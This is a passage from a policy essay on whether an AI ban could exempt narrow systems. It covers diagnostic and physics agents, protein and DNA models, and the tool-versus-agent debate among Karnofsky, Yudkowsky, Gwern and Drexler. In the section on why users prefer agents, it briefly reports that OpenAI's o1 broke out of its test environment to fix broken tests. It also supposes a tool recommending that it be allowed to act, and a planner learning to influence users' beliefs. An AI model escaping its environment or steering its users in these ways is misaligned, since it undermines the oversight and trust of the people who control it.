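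The 50 calculations range from fluid flow to black holes, and Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. Astra solved 46 even without web access, which suggests that it had memorised much of the literature. Someone could train a separate narrow model for each subfield, but many subfields are probably too small to justify the expense.

Aguirre argues that better nuclear physics doesn't require an AI nuclear physicist, because there are already human ones ("we have those"). The physics results partly support him, because the problems involve applying known techniques to new cases, and agents have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on their own. People still have to decide which questions are worth asking. But the tool that helps physicists most is a general model, so they would lose it under a law that exempted only narrow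 AI.

### Microsoft's medical superintelligence

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, thinks developers can avoid this trade-off by building very powerful systems for particular fields. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes systems that are "problem-oriented and tend towards the domain specific", with limits on their autonomy. He argues that every company and government would have to keep a self-improving superintelligence under control forever, and says he has met nobody with a reassuring account of how to do that. He expects domain-specific superintelligences to be easier to contain while delivering "almost all the benefits of AI".

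Suleyman also rejects the idea of a race to AGI. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) interprets the project partly as Microsoft's attempt to catch up in that race. Both could be true. Suleyman admits that developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster.

His main example is a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system began each case with a few sentences about the patient and had to ask questions and order tests before settling on a diagnosis. One language model played five doctors, including one who tracked the most likely diseases, one who challenged the leading diagnosis and one who objected to wasteful tests.

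This arrangement helped. In one case, OpenAI's o3 model working alone attributed a patient's symptoms to antibiotics, ordered scans, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked whether the patient had swallowed hand sanitiser, which he had, and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

But most of the medical ability came from the general model. On its own, o3 diagnosed 78.6 per cent of cases correctly. The standard panel raised this to 81.9 per cent, and several panels working in parallel reached 85.5 per cent. The system's instructions and purpose are narrow, but Microsoft's team didn't change any of the model's weights, so anyone who removed the instructions would have the general model again.

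Specialised diagnostic programs are much older than those built on general models. Nori and colleagues cite one for kidney disease from 1968, and others for pathology and injuries. These programs spread slowly because experts had to supply the probabilities linking each symptom to each disease. A general model has already learned much of this from text, so it is hard to treat the use of one in a diagnostic system as incidental.

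Suleyman also overstates how badly doctors did. He writes that they "max out at about 20%", but 19.9 per cent was the average for 21 generalists, and the best of them scored 41 per cent. The researchers had also forbidden them to search the web or consult colleagues. He adds that doctors needed more expensive tests, but the tests ordered by the version that scored 85.5 per cent cost $7,184 per case, more than twice the doctors' $2,963. A cheaper version did beat the doctors on both accuracy and cost, scoring 79.9 per cent at about $2,400 per case. All the patients were ill, so the study couldn't measure how often the system would diagnose disease in healthy people.

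Suleyman's other hopes include cheap clean energy and an AI companion for everyone. The energy work might well suit specialised models for materials or power grids. But a companion that teaches any school subject, organises someone's week and offers emotional support is a highly general product, even if its makers tightly limit its autonomy.

### What a narrow-only law would keep, delay and lose

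A law permitting only systems built on narrow models would be stricter than any of the four proposals, but considering it shows how much of AI's benefit an exemption for narrow AI could preserve by itself.

| Benefit | What does the work | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Narrow model | Kept |
| Weather forecasts | Narrow model | Kept |
| Breast screening | Narrow image model | Kept |
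| Drugs like rentosertib | Many narrow models, some language models | Mostly kept, perhaps with a slower search for targets |
| Research calculations in physics | General model | Delayed, since experts can do them by hand |
| Major mathematical proofs | General model with a proof checker | Delayed by an unknown time |
| Diagnosis across all of medicine | General model playing several roles | Lost in its present form |
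| Companions and tutors for any subject | General model | Lost |

The delays could vary widely. A physicist without Astra loses about a day per calculation, or longer outside their own specialty. Mathematicians had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for decades, and nobody knows how much longer they would have needed. But few people outside mathematics and physics will notice the solution, whereas a narrow tool that finds more breast cancers helps patients now.

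"Almost everything" is therefore too strong for narrow AI alone. It is more plausible for Aguirre's wider category, which also allows general models that answer a person's questions but take no action. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought language models of GPT-4's size could produce 20 or 30 years of extraordinary growth even if nobody trained a bigger one. As a compromise, Aguirre also suggests that developers with a fixed compute budget could use half of it to train a general model of near-human ability and half to make that model superhuman in a narrower range of tasks.

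Astra is hard to fit even into this wider category. Chandra and colleagues believe some leading models may already surpass the best human researchers at concrete calculations. Astra completed the work without human hints, so it was acting autonomously, although only within a set problem. Aguirre's scheme could keep that ability in a closely supervised tool, but it would have to limit how general and autonomous such models became.

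### Whether people can afford to wait

Some critics object that a ban would give up AI's greatest benefits even with a generous exemption for narrow systems, because only superintelligence could cure ageing and most disease in time for people alive today. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this case from the standpoint of existing people in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, and concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

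A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose someone would live another 40 years without superintelligence and another 400 if it went well. Even with a 90 per cent chance that it killed them immediately, their expected remaining life would be 40 years, a tenth of 400. At any lower risk, going ahead would increase it. Bostrom's models also account for safety progress, quality of life and people's preference for nearer benefits, and maximum speed isn't always the best option in them. According to the summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), he often recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

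The calculation leaves out a lot that people care about, including future generations and whether their own children survive them. Bostrom doesn't present it as a complete moral view. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who admires much of Bostrom's earlier work, calls the case for speeding up "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström, who is 58, is one of the existing people whose interests Bostrom considers, and he fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

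Aguirre concedes that cures would take longer without superintelligence and calls this "a real cost". He argues that waiting leaves the choice open. If people later learn to build superintelligence safely, almost everyone will still receive the benefits, whereas a fatal mistake would rule them out for everyone. He adds that medical advances would be worth little if AI caused a global war or the collapse of society.

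This is a strong argument for humanity as a whole, but a weaker one for someone who is already old or ill, because dying during the wait is irreversible too. That person's loss depends on how much sooner superintelligence would deliver a cure, and judging by rentosertib, the gain could be smaller than Bostrom's surgery analogy implies. Proffitt puts median survival after a diagnosis of pulmonary fibrosis at two to four years. Many patients diagnosed in 2026 will die before the drug's planned approval date, even though its designers finished their work years ago and no law has delayed it.

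## Do specialised scientific models stay narrow as they grow?

An exemption for narrow AI assumes that a model that is narrow when a regulator approves it will stay narrow after its developers make it ten times bigger. That assumption needs checking in biology, where the largest models now take about as much computation to train as mid-sized language models, and many of the newest contain a language model.

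A scientific model could stop being narrow because it gains unplanned abilities as it grows, or because its developers build it on a general language model. A model could also stay narrow while its training method works just as well in other fields. A ban would have to deal with each case differently.

### What ESM3 and Evo 2 can do beyond their training task

According to *ESM3*, EvolutionaryScale's own account of its protein model, engineers turned each protein's sequence, three-dimensional structure and function into tokens, hid some of them, and trained the model to predict what was missing. This training also lets ESM3 start from a completely blank protein, so users can have it design proteins to order by specifying a few atoms, a fragment of sequence or a keyword for the function they want.

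ESM3's best-known result is a new green fluorescent protein, a relative of the one that makes some jellyfish glow. The researchers gave ESM3 the structure of a few key parts of the natural protein and tested 96 of its designs in the lab. One glowed at a fiftieth of the natural brightness. They then had ESM3 continue from that design and tested another 96, several of which were about as bright as natural versions. The brightest differs from its closest known relative at 96 of its 229 positions. EvolutionaryScale estimates that a difference that large would take more than 500 million years to evolve naturally.

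Larger versions of ESM3 also solved harder design problems, such as bringing together amino acids that are far apart in the sequence. EvolutionaryScale says the model "can self-improve", meaning that engineers can use ESM3's ratings of its own designs as feedback for further training, which makes it better at designing proteins. But the Sanders–Casar bill counts modifying a system's own functions as a forbidden trait, and a prosecutor could cite the developer's website as evidence of it.

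Evo 2 is a model that learned to predict the next letter of DNA. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), its paper in *Nature*, reports that it can predict which mutations are harmful, including mutations in the breast-cancer gene BRCA1, without any training on that task. Evolution tends to remove harmful mutations, so a model that has learned what DNA normally looks like will assign them a low probability. Evo 2 also writes sequences as long as a small genome. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* describes how researchers steered earlier Evo models by giving them the DNA that usually surrounds a certain kind of gene and having them write a new gene to fit.

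These abilities go well beyond filling in blanks, but all of them are biological. One experiment tested Evo 2 on something else.

### Logic puzzles written in DNA

Language models can learn a new task from examples in their input, without any change to their weights. Many researchers thought this ability, called in-context learning, depended on special properties of human language. Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) looked for it in Evo 2 in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*.

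The researchers wrote 100 rules that turn one string of eight binary digits into another, for example by reversing the string, flipping every digit or reporting which digit is more common. For each trial they picked two DNA letters at random to stand for 0 and 1, and a third to separate the examples. They gave Evo 2 between 1 and 128 examples of a rule, then tested whether it could apply the rule to a new string. They gave the same puzzles, written in arbitrary digits, to Qwen3, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

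With 128 examples, the two larger versions of Evo 2 got more than 40 per cent of the answers exactly right, while the best Qwen3 model got nearly 35 per cent. Accuracy in both families rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of examples doubled. Always guessing the most common answer in the examples did much worse and didn't improve with more examples, so the models must have used the new string to work out their answers.

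Evo 2's lead over Qwen3 means little. Qwen3 did far better when the puzzles used ordinary 0s and 1s, because its training data included such puzzles, while Evo 2 was trained on long runs of the same few letters. Each model also had only eight trials per rule, so Evo 2's 62.5 per cent on flipping every digit is just five correct answers. Breslow and colleagues present the result as proof that a DNA model can do in-context learning, and don't claim that Evo 2 is better at it.

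Even so, the result matters for anyone who wants to define narrowness by training data, because Evo 2 was trained almost entirely on DNA and learned a general skill that has nothing to do with genes. The researchers suggest looking for the same skill in models of climate, physics and chess.

This is the only competence outside biology that published research has shown in ESM3 or Evo 2, and it is slight. Solving fewer than half of a set of eight-digit puzzles, after seeing half of all possible inputs, is far from being able to write a program or plan a purchase. Nobody has shown either model doing anything useful outside biology. Accuracy rose clearly between the versions of Evo 2 with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, but hardly at all between 7 billion and 40 billion.

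### Where larger protein models stop improving

Protein models have run into a similar limit on one of their main tasks, predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists three families of models in which medium-sized versions do best. In ESM2, a version with 650 million parameters beats one with 15 billion. In xTrimoPGLM, a version with 3 billion beats one with 100 billion, and in ProGen3, versions with 1 billion and 3 billion beat one with 46 billion.

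Their explanation starts from how these models rate a mutation:

score = log p(mutated protein) − log p(natural protein)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to a sequence. A score near zero suggests a harmless mutation, and a very negative score suggests a damaging one. A tiny model gives similar probabilities to the different amino acids at each position, so it scores nearly every mutation as harmless. A very large model can give the natural sequence such a high probability that nearly every mutation scores as very damaging. Neither can rank mutations well. Across 154 laboratory experiments, Hou and colleagues found that predictions were best when the model gave the natural amino acid a probability of about 0.3.

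PTEN, a protein that suppresses tumours, is a clear example. About a fifth of its mutations do serious damage. The ESM2 version with 150 million parameters reproduced that split, and its ranking of the mutations had a correlation of 0.55 with their measured effect on cell growth. The correlation was below 0.3 for both the smallest version, with 8 million parameters, and the largest, with 15 billion.

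Other evidence supports this. In a review of the field on a personal blog, arogozhnikov (2026) reports the researcher Pascal Notin's finding that performance on this task levels off after about 1 billion parameters and falls after 5 billion. Simple methods that combine a protein's structure with the sequences of its relatives beat models with billions of parameters, and Evo 2 is near the bottom of the main leaderboard.

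Model size still matters in biology. Larger versions of ESM3 were better at designing proteins, and *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins*, the paper that introduced ProGen3, found that larger models produce workable proteins from more families. Larger models also tend to be better at predicting the effects of mutations after training on laboratory measurements, which suggests that they have learned more than the simple score measures.

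Weak gains on one task also don't prove that a model is staying narrow. Language models became general even though their progress on individual tasks has been erratic. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025) cites a review of 46 language-model tasks, of which only 39 per cent improved predictably with scale. Protein models' training data is a better reason to think they will stay narrow, because it contains nothing about law, software or people.

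This plateau probably matters to regulators mainly because it affects developers' incentives. If a protein model with a billion parameters works well enough, few laboratories will want to pay for one with a trillion. But they will look for other ways to improve their models, and the blogger arogozhnikov thinks the most likely one is richer data, since protein sequences alone don't give a model enough information. He or she suggests adding information about what proteins do and how they interact, perhaps including written descriptions. Much of that information is in scientific papers, and language models are the best models at using papers.

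### Biology models with a language model inside

C2S-Scale is a family of language models from Yale and Google that read measurements of single cells as text. Google Research's *Teaching machines the language of biology* explains how the researchers listed the names of each cell's most active genes in order of activity, and called the list a "cell sentence". A language model can read this list like any other text and answer a question in English about what kind of cell it describes.

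The largest version began as Gemma 2, a general language model with 27 billion parameters that Google had trained on web pages, computer code and scientific articles. According to the van Dijk Lab's *C2S-Scale-Gemma-27B model card*, the team then trained it further on data from more than 57 million human and mouse cells. Google's *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway* reports that the model generated a new hypothesis about cancer cells, and that laboratory tests on living cells confirmed it.

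Developers have good reasons to start from a language model. In *Scaling Large Language Models For Next-Generation Single-Cell Analysis*, Rizvi, Levine and colleagues (2025) criticise specialised single-cell models as hard to scale, inflexible and poor at using text. Language models have also already been trained on much of the biology literature. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *PertMind*, go further and argue that biology models lack "supervision, not stored knowledge".

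PertMind, their attempt to supply the supervision, is a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, trained to predict whether a drug will make a given gene in a given type of cell more active, less active or neither. The training rewarded answers that matched real experiments, drawn from a collection of about 100 million cell profiles. The original Qwen3 model already produced the right answers some of the time, and the training made it choose them more often. The model also improved at related tasks it had never practised, such as working out which drug had caused a given response. Much of PertMind's knowledge of biology was therefore already in the general model.

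*Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of the field, found that most recent biology models that reason in text build on some version of Qwen3. Other developers attach a language model to a specialised one. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models in which a small version of Evo 2 reads the DNA and produces lists of numbers, and a thin extra layer converts these into a form that a language model can process alongside words. The researchers left Evo 2's weights unchanged, so that part of the system is as narrow as before, but a general language model writes the answers.

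In *Intern-S1-Pro*, the Intern-S1-Pro Team (2026) describes a trillion-parameter model from Shanghai AI Laboratory as a "Specializable Generalist". The model handles more than 100 specialised tasks in chemistry, materials, biology and earth science, performs comparably to leading open models on general tests, and can plan and carry out scientific work by itself. The team reports that it beats specialised models even when they were trained on similar data. But it is also far larger than they are, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of general training from the benefit of size. In *General-purpose foundation models surpass specialized ones on chemical property prediction tasks*, Ostarkov and Semakin (2026) similarly found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, neither of which was built for chemistry, made better predictions than specialised chemistry models where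 data are scarce.

A regulator can learn from the label "biology model" what a system is used for, but very little about what else it can do, because that depends on how much of the original language model's ability has survived. Specialised training sometimes seriously damages that ability. *MemSFT* (2026) found that retraining all of Qwen3's weights on DNA, RNA and protein tasks badly hurt its mathematics and its ability to follow instructions. Training a small add-on instead of the whole network did less harm. Other training leaves general ability almost unchanged. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3 models to judge which papers would attract more citations, and the smaller of their two main models went from 78.6 to 79.1 per cent on a mathematics test.

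Wu and colleagues report that PertMind kept its general language abilities, while the C2S-Scale model card lists no tests of those abilities. Developers regard the loss of general skills as a fault and are getting better at preventing it, so a regulator can't rely on specialised training to make a model narrow.

The problem would be worst under a law that stopped the development of new general models but exempted science. A laboratory that wanted a better C2S-Scale would need a better language model to build it on. If nobody else could legally supply one, the laboratory would have a legitimate scientific reason to train one itself. The exemption would then allow the kind of training run the law was meant to stop, and the laboratory could keep the resulting general model.

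### Narrow programs from a general recipe

DeepMind's game-playing programs show how a model can stay narrow while its method spreads to other uses. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had learned partly from records of human games. Its successor AlphaZero started with only the rules. For each position, a neural network produced a set of promising moves and an estimate of the chance of winning. A search program explored possible continuations from these moves and usually found better moves than the network's own. DeepMind then trained the network to match the search results and predict who had won, and repeated the cycle over millions of games the program played against itself.

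Nothing in this procedure is specific to Go. DeepMind also used it for chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and AlphaZero beat the leading program in each. The next version, MuZero, was not given the rules either. It learned to predict those consequences of its moves that mattered for winning, and it mastered the three board games and 57 Atari video games. DeepMind later used MuZero to compress YouTube videos, and combined AlphaZero's method with a language model to make the theorem prover AlphaProof.

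Each of the game-playing networks was narrow. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the one that played chess couldn't play Go. An inspector who examined only the finished programs would have found harmless, specialised programs. But the method used to train them was general, as DeepMind said in the title of its 2018 *Science* paper on AlphaZero, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*.

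The recipe needs an easy and exact way to score the result, such as checking who won a game or having a computer verify a proof, and most human work lacks one. But researchers keep finding new sources of scores. PertMind's scores came from laboratory measurements, and its training method came from DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model. ESM3's fill-in-the-blank training also came from language research. Both methods moved from general AI into science, which is less of a concern for a ban than movement in the other direction.

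Work on the scientific model Intern-S1-Pro produced a training technique that isn't specific to science and that any company could use to train a large chatbot. Like many very large models, Intern-S1-Pro consists of numerous sub-networks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. Training slows down or crashes when some chips have much more work than others, so the team sorted the experts into groups, one per chip, and always chose the same number from each group. They made the model four times larger than its predecessor and lost only about 20 per cent in training efficiency.

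A ban that applies only to finished systems would permit all of this work. A ban that also restricts research on AI algorithms, as Scher and colleagues propose, needs a second exemption for methods, which is harder to write. If the exemption covered only methods that were already public, laboratories could retrain AlphaFold 2, but the rule would have prevented them from inventing it, because its accuracy depended on a new network design. If the exemption covered any research done for a narrow purpose, it would have allowed AlphaZero, which was built to play board games but introduced a more general learning algorithm.

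A reviewer could try to judge each method by how widely it might apply. AlphaFold 2's design relies on comparing related proteins and would be hard to use for ordinary text, whereas Intern-S1-Pro's grouping of experts would help with almost anything. Many methods will be harder to judge. Evo 2's network, for example, mixes two kinds of layer to handle very long stretches of DNA, and long documents pose a similar problem for language models. A cautious reviewer might block publication of such a design, and genome research would lose a useful tool.

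### Which models a regulator could treat as narrow

The safest cases are models trained on one kind of data to produce one kind of result, such as AlphaFold 2, the GraphCast weather model and the breast-screening software in the Swedish trial. Users can't give these models a new task through the input, and a larger version would still return a protein shape, a forecast or a risk score. A regulator could reasonably exempt them as a class without limiting their size.

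ESM3 and Evo 2 are narrow on present evidence, but a regulator should be less confident about them. They are very broad within biology, they accept open-ended prompts, and Evo 2 has learned at least one abstract skill. The evidence also covers only the sizes built so far, about 100 billion parameters for ESM3 and 40 billion for Evo 2. It would make sense to exempt models like these up to roughly that scale and to test much larger ones for unexpected abilities. The exemption should also lapse if anyone trains them on ordinary text. That would be easy with Evo 2, because it reads its input one byte at a time and bytes can encode English as well as DNA.

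Models that contain a general language model shouldn't count as narrow, whatever their developers use them for. The regulator should assume that such a model has all the abilities of its underlying language model, unless the developer shows that specialised training has removed some of them. PertMind might well be allowed on that basis, since a language model with 4 billion parameters is weak by 2026 standards. Intern-S1-Pro would need the same permission as any other general model with a trillion parameters.

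## Does the boundary hold when permitted tools are combined into agents?

Developers can also build a general system by connecting narrow ones, without training anything. Several programs that are each too limited to worry a regulator may together form an agent that pursues goals in many fields. Writers on AI risk began arguing about this more than a decade before anyone drafted a ban, starting with the simpler question of whether an AI that only gives advice would stay that way.

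### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for tool AI in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. The relevant part, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, uses Google Maps as its example. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. In Karnofsky's account, a tool calculates which action would best achieve some aim, using a fixed set of data, and then explains the answer to its user. An agent makes the same calculation and carries out the action. He argued that programmers can leave out the acting, even in a very general AI, as long as they can separate it from the calculating. He saw no reason to expect such a program to deceive anyone, because it would have no aim that deception could serve.

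Karnofsky had tried out the idea a year earlier on Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype. In *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), they discuss a few lines of code for a general version of Google Maps. The program would predict the outcome of each possible action, score it by the user's wishes and report the best action. Tallinn objected that anyone could turn this into an agent by adding a simple "master" program. His example was one that repeatedly queried the tool to find out which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. When he asked whether such a loop would be easy to add, Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely", but he doubted that people would want one. Karnofsky had written that Google Maps could drive a car only if someone connected the two, which was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

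Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, replied that a planner is hard to make safe even if it never acts. No program can examine every possible plan, so it needs shortcuts, and the shortcuts affect which plans it finds. People may also be unable to check a plan. If the program recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, they have to trust that the protein will fold as predicted. Programmers could reward the program for plans that users understand and accept, but that would also reward it for influencing what users believe. Yudkowsky added that most software already acts without asking, as a car does when it applies its stability control.

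Narrow tools have since weakened his point about checking, at least in some fields. AlphaFold independently predicts how a protein folds, and a proof checker can confirm a proof that nobody understands. No such checker exists for a business strategy or a military plan.

Karnofsky was right that a very general AI could work as a tool. Language models are general, and most people first used them much as he described, reading an answer and deciding what to do with it. But if one programmer can make an AI a tool by replacing "carry out the action" with "report the action", another can reverse the change. Karnofsky described a gradual version of this, in which people let an AI collect data under human review and stop reviewing each step once it proves reliable. A system administrator who commented on his post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, already worked this way, writing programs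 to answer questions and, once they did so reliably, giving them the power to act with as little human input as possible.

### Why users prefer agents

Car companies were strongly tempted to connect route planning to driving. The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will likewise turn tools into agents nearly everywhere, because agents are worth more and learn better.

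The economic argument is that the person becomes the slowest part of the process. If human oversight takes up half the time a trading program needs for a decision, no improvement to the program can more than double its speed. In general:

maximum speed-up from better AI = 1 ÷ (share of the time taken by the person)

Suppose an AI drafts a purchase order in one minute and a manager takes nine minutes to approve it. Removing the manager would save nine minutes, while even an infinitely fast AI would save only one. The manager may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of programs. Gwern writes that from around 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

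Gwern argues that agents have an advantage in learning because they can choose which data to collect and which experiments to try. AlphaGo approached professional strength by predicting human moves, but became superhuman only by playing against itself. Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof is that an agent can always choose to act as a tool by only answering questions.

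The economic argument has held up well. If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says in *Aren't AIs just tools?* that AI companies are trying to make their models more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. The learning argument did worse at first, because language models gained most of their breadth by predicting a fixed collection of text, without taking actions. But recent gains have come increasingly from post-training, which often rewards a model for completing a task, and from extra computation while the model works. According to If Anyone Builds It, training models to be more effective also tends to make them more driven. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

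A tool may recommend that its user turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents*, a short online post, gives the hypothetical example of someone who asks a very capable tool for the best plan using the resources they have. Those resources include the tool, so the best plan may be to let the tool act on their behalf.

A tool exemption might still work. Gwern accepts that regulation could slow or stop the adoption of agents, and a ban that exempted only tools would be such regulation. But almost every user of an exempt tool would have a financial reason to let it act without a person in between, and could often do so without the developer's help.

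### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, questioned whether anyone would need a general agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he observes that people build AI to perform tasks, and argues that developers can provide a separate service for each task, such as translation or engineering design, with a limited goal and limited resources. Developing new services is itself a task that AI can increasingly perform, so the services would eventually cover almost everything people want done. The collection would then be as general as AGI, although no single program in it had plans for the world. A self-driving car with a voice interface is a small example, because it combines separate components for vision, planning and speech.

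A regulator could examine and permit each service in this model, so the model seems very well suited to an exemption. But Drexler warns that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that connected services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. His collection also includes a service that coordinates the others. This coordinator has to interpret almost any request and work out which services can meet it, so it is general even if every program it calls is narrow.

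Language models changed Drexler's view of how easily people could build such a coordinator. In a later update, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he says he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but one language model can translate, summarise and write code. He concedes that general agents "may be more directly accessible than previously thought". He still sees no good argument for building powerful, unitary agents, and notes that companies usually adapt general models to particular jobs and connect them to other programs. The agents of 2026 fit that description fairly well. They have separate tools for searching, calculating and running code, as Drexler expected, but a general model chooses among them.

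### A farm run by exempt tools

Suppose an apple grower wants to sell this year's crop for as much as possible. She has four narrow tools: a weather model, an image model that recognises diseased leaves, a route planner for trucks and a bot that sells goods in online auctions. She combines them into an agent by adding a small language model as the planner, a file for notes and a short program that runs in a loop.

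1. The loop sends the language model her goal, the notes so far and a description of the four narrow programs.
2. The language model produces a request for a ten-day forecast. The loop runs the weather model, which predicts a frost in six days, and saves the result in the notes.
3. On the next pass, the language model requests a check of the orchard photographs. The image model finds disease in two of the nine fields.
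4. The language model combines these results into a plan to pick the seven healthy fields before the frost, and requests routes for the trucks.
5. It then sets a minimum price, and the auction bot sells the apples.
6. The loop starts again and continues until someone stops it.

| Component | What it supplies | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Four narrow programs | Expert skill | The language model has to guess the weather and the state of the trees |
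| Small language model | Generality | A fixed script could still sell apples, but could do nothing else |
| Notes | Continuity | Every pass starts from nothing |
| Loop with access to the trucks and the auction account | Autonomy | The grower reads each suggestion and decides what to do |

If she replaced the four programs with a pharmacy's appointment book, stock list and ordering system, the same language model and loop could do much of the pharmacy's office work. The generality therefore comes from the language model. If she changed the loop to print each instruction and wait for her approval, the system would become a tool again.

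The example combines an autonomous auction bot, a small general language model and highly capable narrow programs, the kinds of system Aguirre considers least worrying. Each is high in only one of his three properties, but the combination has some of all three.

An agent built from permitted tools can be much better at some tasks than others. One that combines a frost-forecasting model with a small language model forecasts frost better than any person could, but its decisions about how to use the forecast are only as good as the language model's. Errors also accumulate. If the language model gets each step right 95 per cent of the time and can't recover from mistakes, the agent will complete a 100-step task less than 1 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it will succeed about 37 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent, about 90 per cent. This helps explain why loops like AutoGPT,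 which became popular in 2023, usually got lost on long tasks, while similar loops work much better with stronger models.

A system built from narrow tools could far exceed people at essentially all cognitive tasks only if it had excellent programs for nearly all of those tasks, or a planner that was itself close to superhuman. Building that many programs would take an enormous amount of work, and such a planner would already be the kind of model a ban is meant to prevent. It is therefore much easier to make an agent by connecting weak tools than to make a superintelligence that way.

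### Composites that people have built

The Virtual Lab is a well-documented scientific example, described by Kyle Swanson, James Zou and colleagues in *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (*Nature*, 2025). The researchers wanted nanobodies (small antibody fragments) that would bind to newer variants of the Covid virus. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o play a principal investigator, several specialist scientists and a critic, who discussed the project in a series of meetings. A human researcher set the agenda and wrote about 1 per cent of the words.

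The agents decided to modify four known nanobodies and wrote code that combined three specialised programs. The protein language model ESM scored possible mutations, AlphaFold-Multimer predicted how each nanobody would fit against the virus, and Rosetta estimated how tightly it would bind. This workflow produced 92 designs, which people then made and tested. Two bound better to a recent variant while still binding strongly to the original virus.

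GPT-4o couldn't have predicted those structures by itself, and AlphaFold couldn't have chosen the project or written the code. As in the apple example, the general model made the plan, but the Virtual Lab had much less autonomy because people set its task and did the physical experiments. That makes it close to what Aguirre means by tool AI.

The strongest composites of 2026 are simpler, often just one very capable model with a few tools. The agents that proved the Navier–Stokes result are the clearest example. In Chandra and colleagues' physics test, GPT-6 Astra did nearly as well without web access as with it, which suggests that little of such a system's ability comes from its connections. Similarly, Microsoft's panel of simulated doctors only modestly improved the accuracy of a general model that was already good. Connections matter more when a task requires action, since a model with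 no tools can't order a chemical or run an experiment.

People have also built capable composites without a general model. In 2009, Ross King and colleagues reported in *Science* that a robot scientist called Adam had proposed which yeast genes were responsible for certain enzymes, chosen experiments to test its proposals and carried them out. Insilico's Chemistry42 and DeepMind's AlphaZero are composites too. Each is limited to the kind of problem its builders had in mind, because they wrote the coordinating program for that purpose. There is no well-known example of a composite that is both broad and highly capable without a general model at its centre, so anyone drafting a ban can concentrate on the planner and worry less about the programs it might call.

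### What the drafts leave out

MIRI's draft contains little about how people connect models. Scher and colleagues would restrict research that advances frontier AI, and they define the methods used to create frontier models very broadly, including network designs, training data and training algorithms. But the definition excludes methods that "do not change the parameters of a trained model, such as prompting". Scaffolding doesn't change them either, so on a plain reading, a company could keep developing better loops, memories and tools for existing models. The draft's list of approved techniques wouldn't prevent this, because it applies only to larger training runs.

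The draft bans superintelligence "by any means", and it defines AI as a computational system, which could include a system made by combining permitted tools. But it defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, and regulators can't wait until a combined system has that capability. The draft also presumes that a developer who breaks the training limits is trying to build superintelligence, but that wouldn't help regulators when a developer combines tools without breaking those limits.

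The rules for chips would allow a fairly powerful agent. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that could stay unmonitored, have enough memory to run a language model with 400 billion parameters. Such a model needs about 8 × 10^11 operations per token, so even at a tenth of their maximum speed, the chips could produce about 2,000 tokens per second, or more than 170 million a day. The owner could also train the model to plan better. The draft requires no approval for training runs below 10^22 FLOP, which is enough to train a model of that size on about four billion tokens of examples.

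Scher and colleagues focus on training, and explain that controls on how people use AI would have to be more invasive. They accept that governments would need such controls if somebody had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe in use. The exclusion for prompting is therefore reasonable only if no existing model could become that dangerous with better scaffolding. That was easier to believe when they published the draft in 2025, and it becomes less safe to assume with each stronger model released before a treaty takes effect. The Director-General could respond by changing the definition of restricted research, using the same emergency power that covers the compute thresholds.

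The Sanders–Casar phrase about easy modification covers scaffolding more directly, since adding a loop and a web browser to a model is one of the easiest modifications. A developer couldn't avoid the ban by leaving customers to add them.

But taken literally, the phrase could cover almost anything. An engineer could "modify" AlphaFold by attaching a general language model, which would supply nearly all of the combined system's broad abilities. A court would probably reject that reading, but drafters could rule it out by counting only abilities that come mainly from the system under review. AlphaFold would then stay exempt, while a language model that needed only a loop to become an agent would not.

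Aguirre's compute caps are also better suited to agents built from several tools, because they apply to the whole system, but the caps are too high to affect a small agent like the apple grower's.

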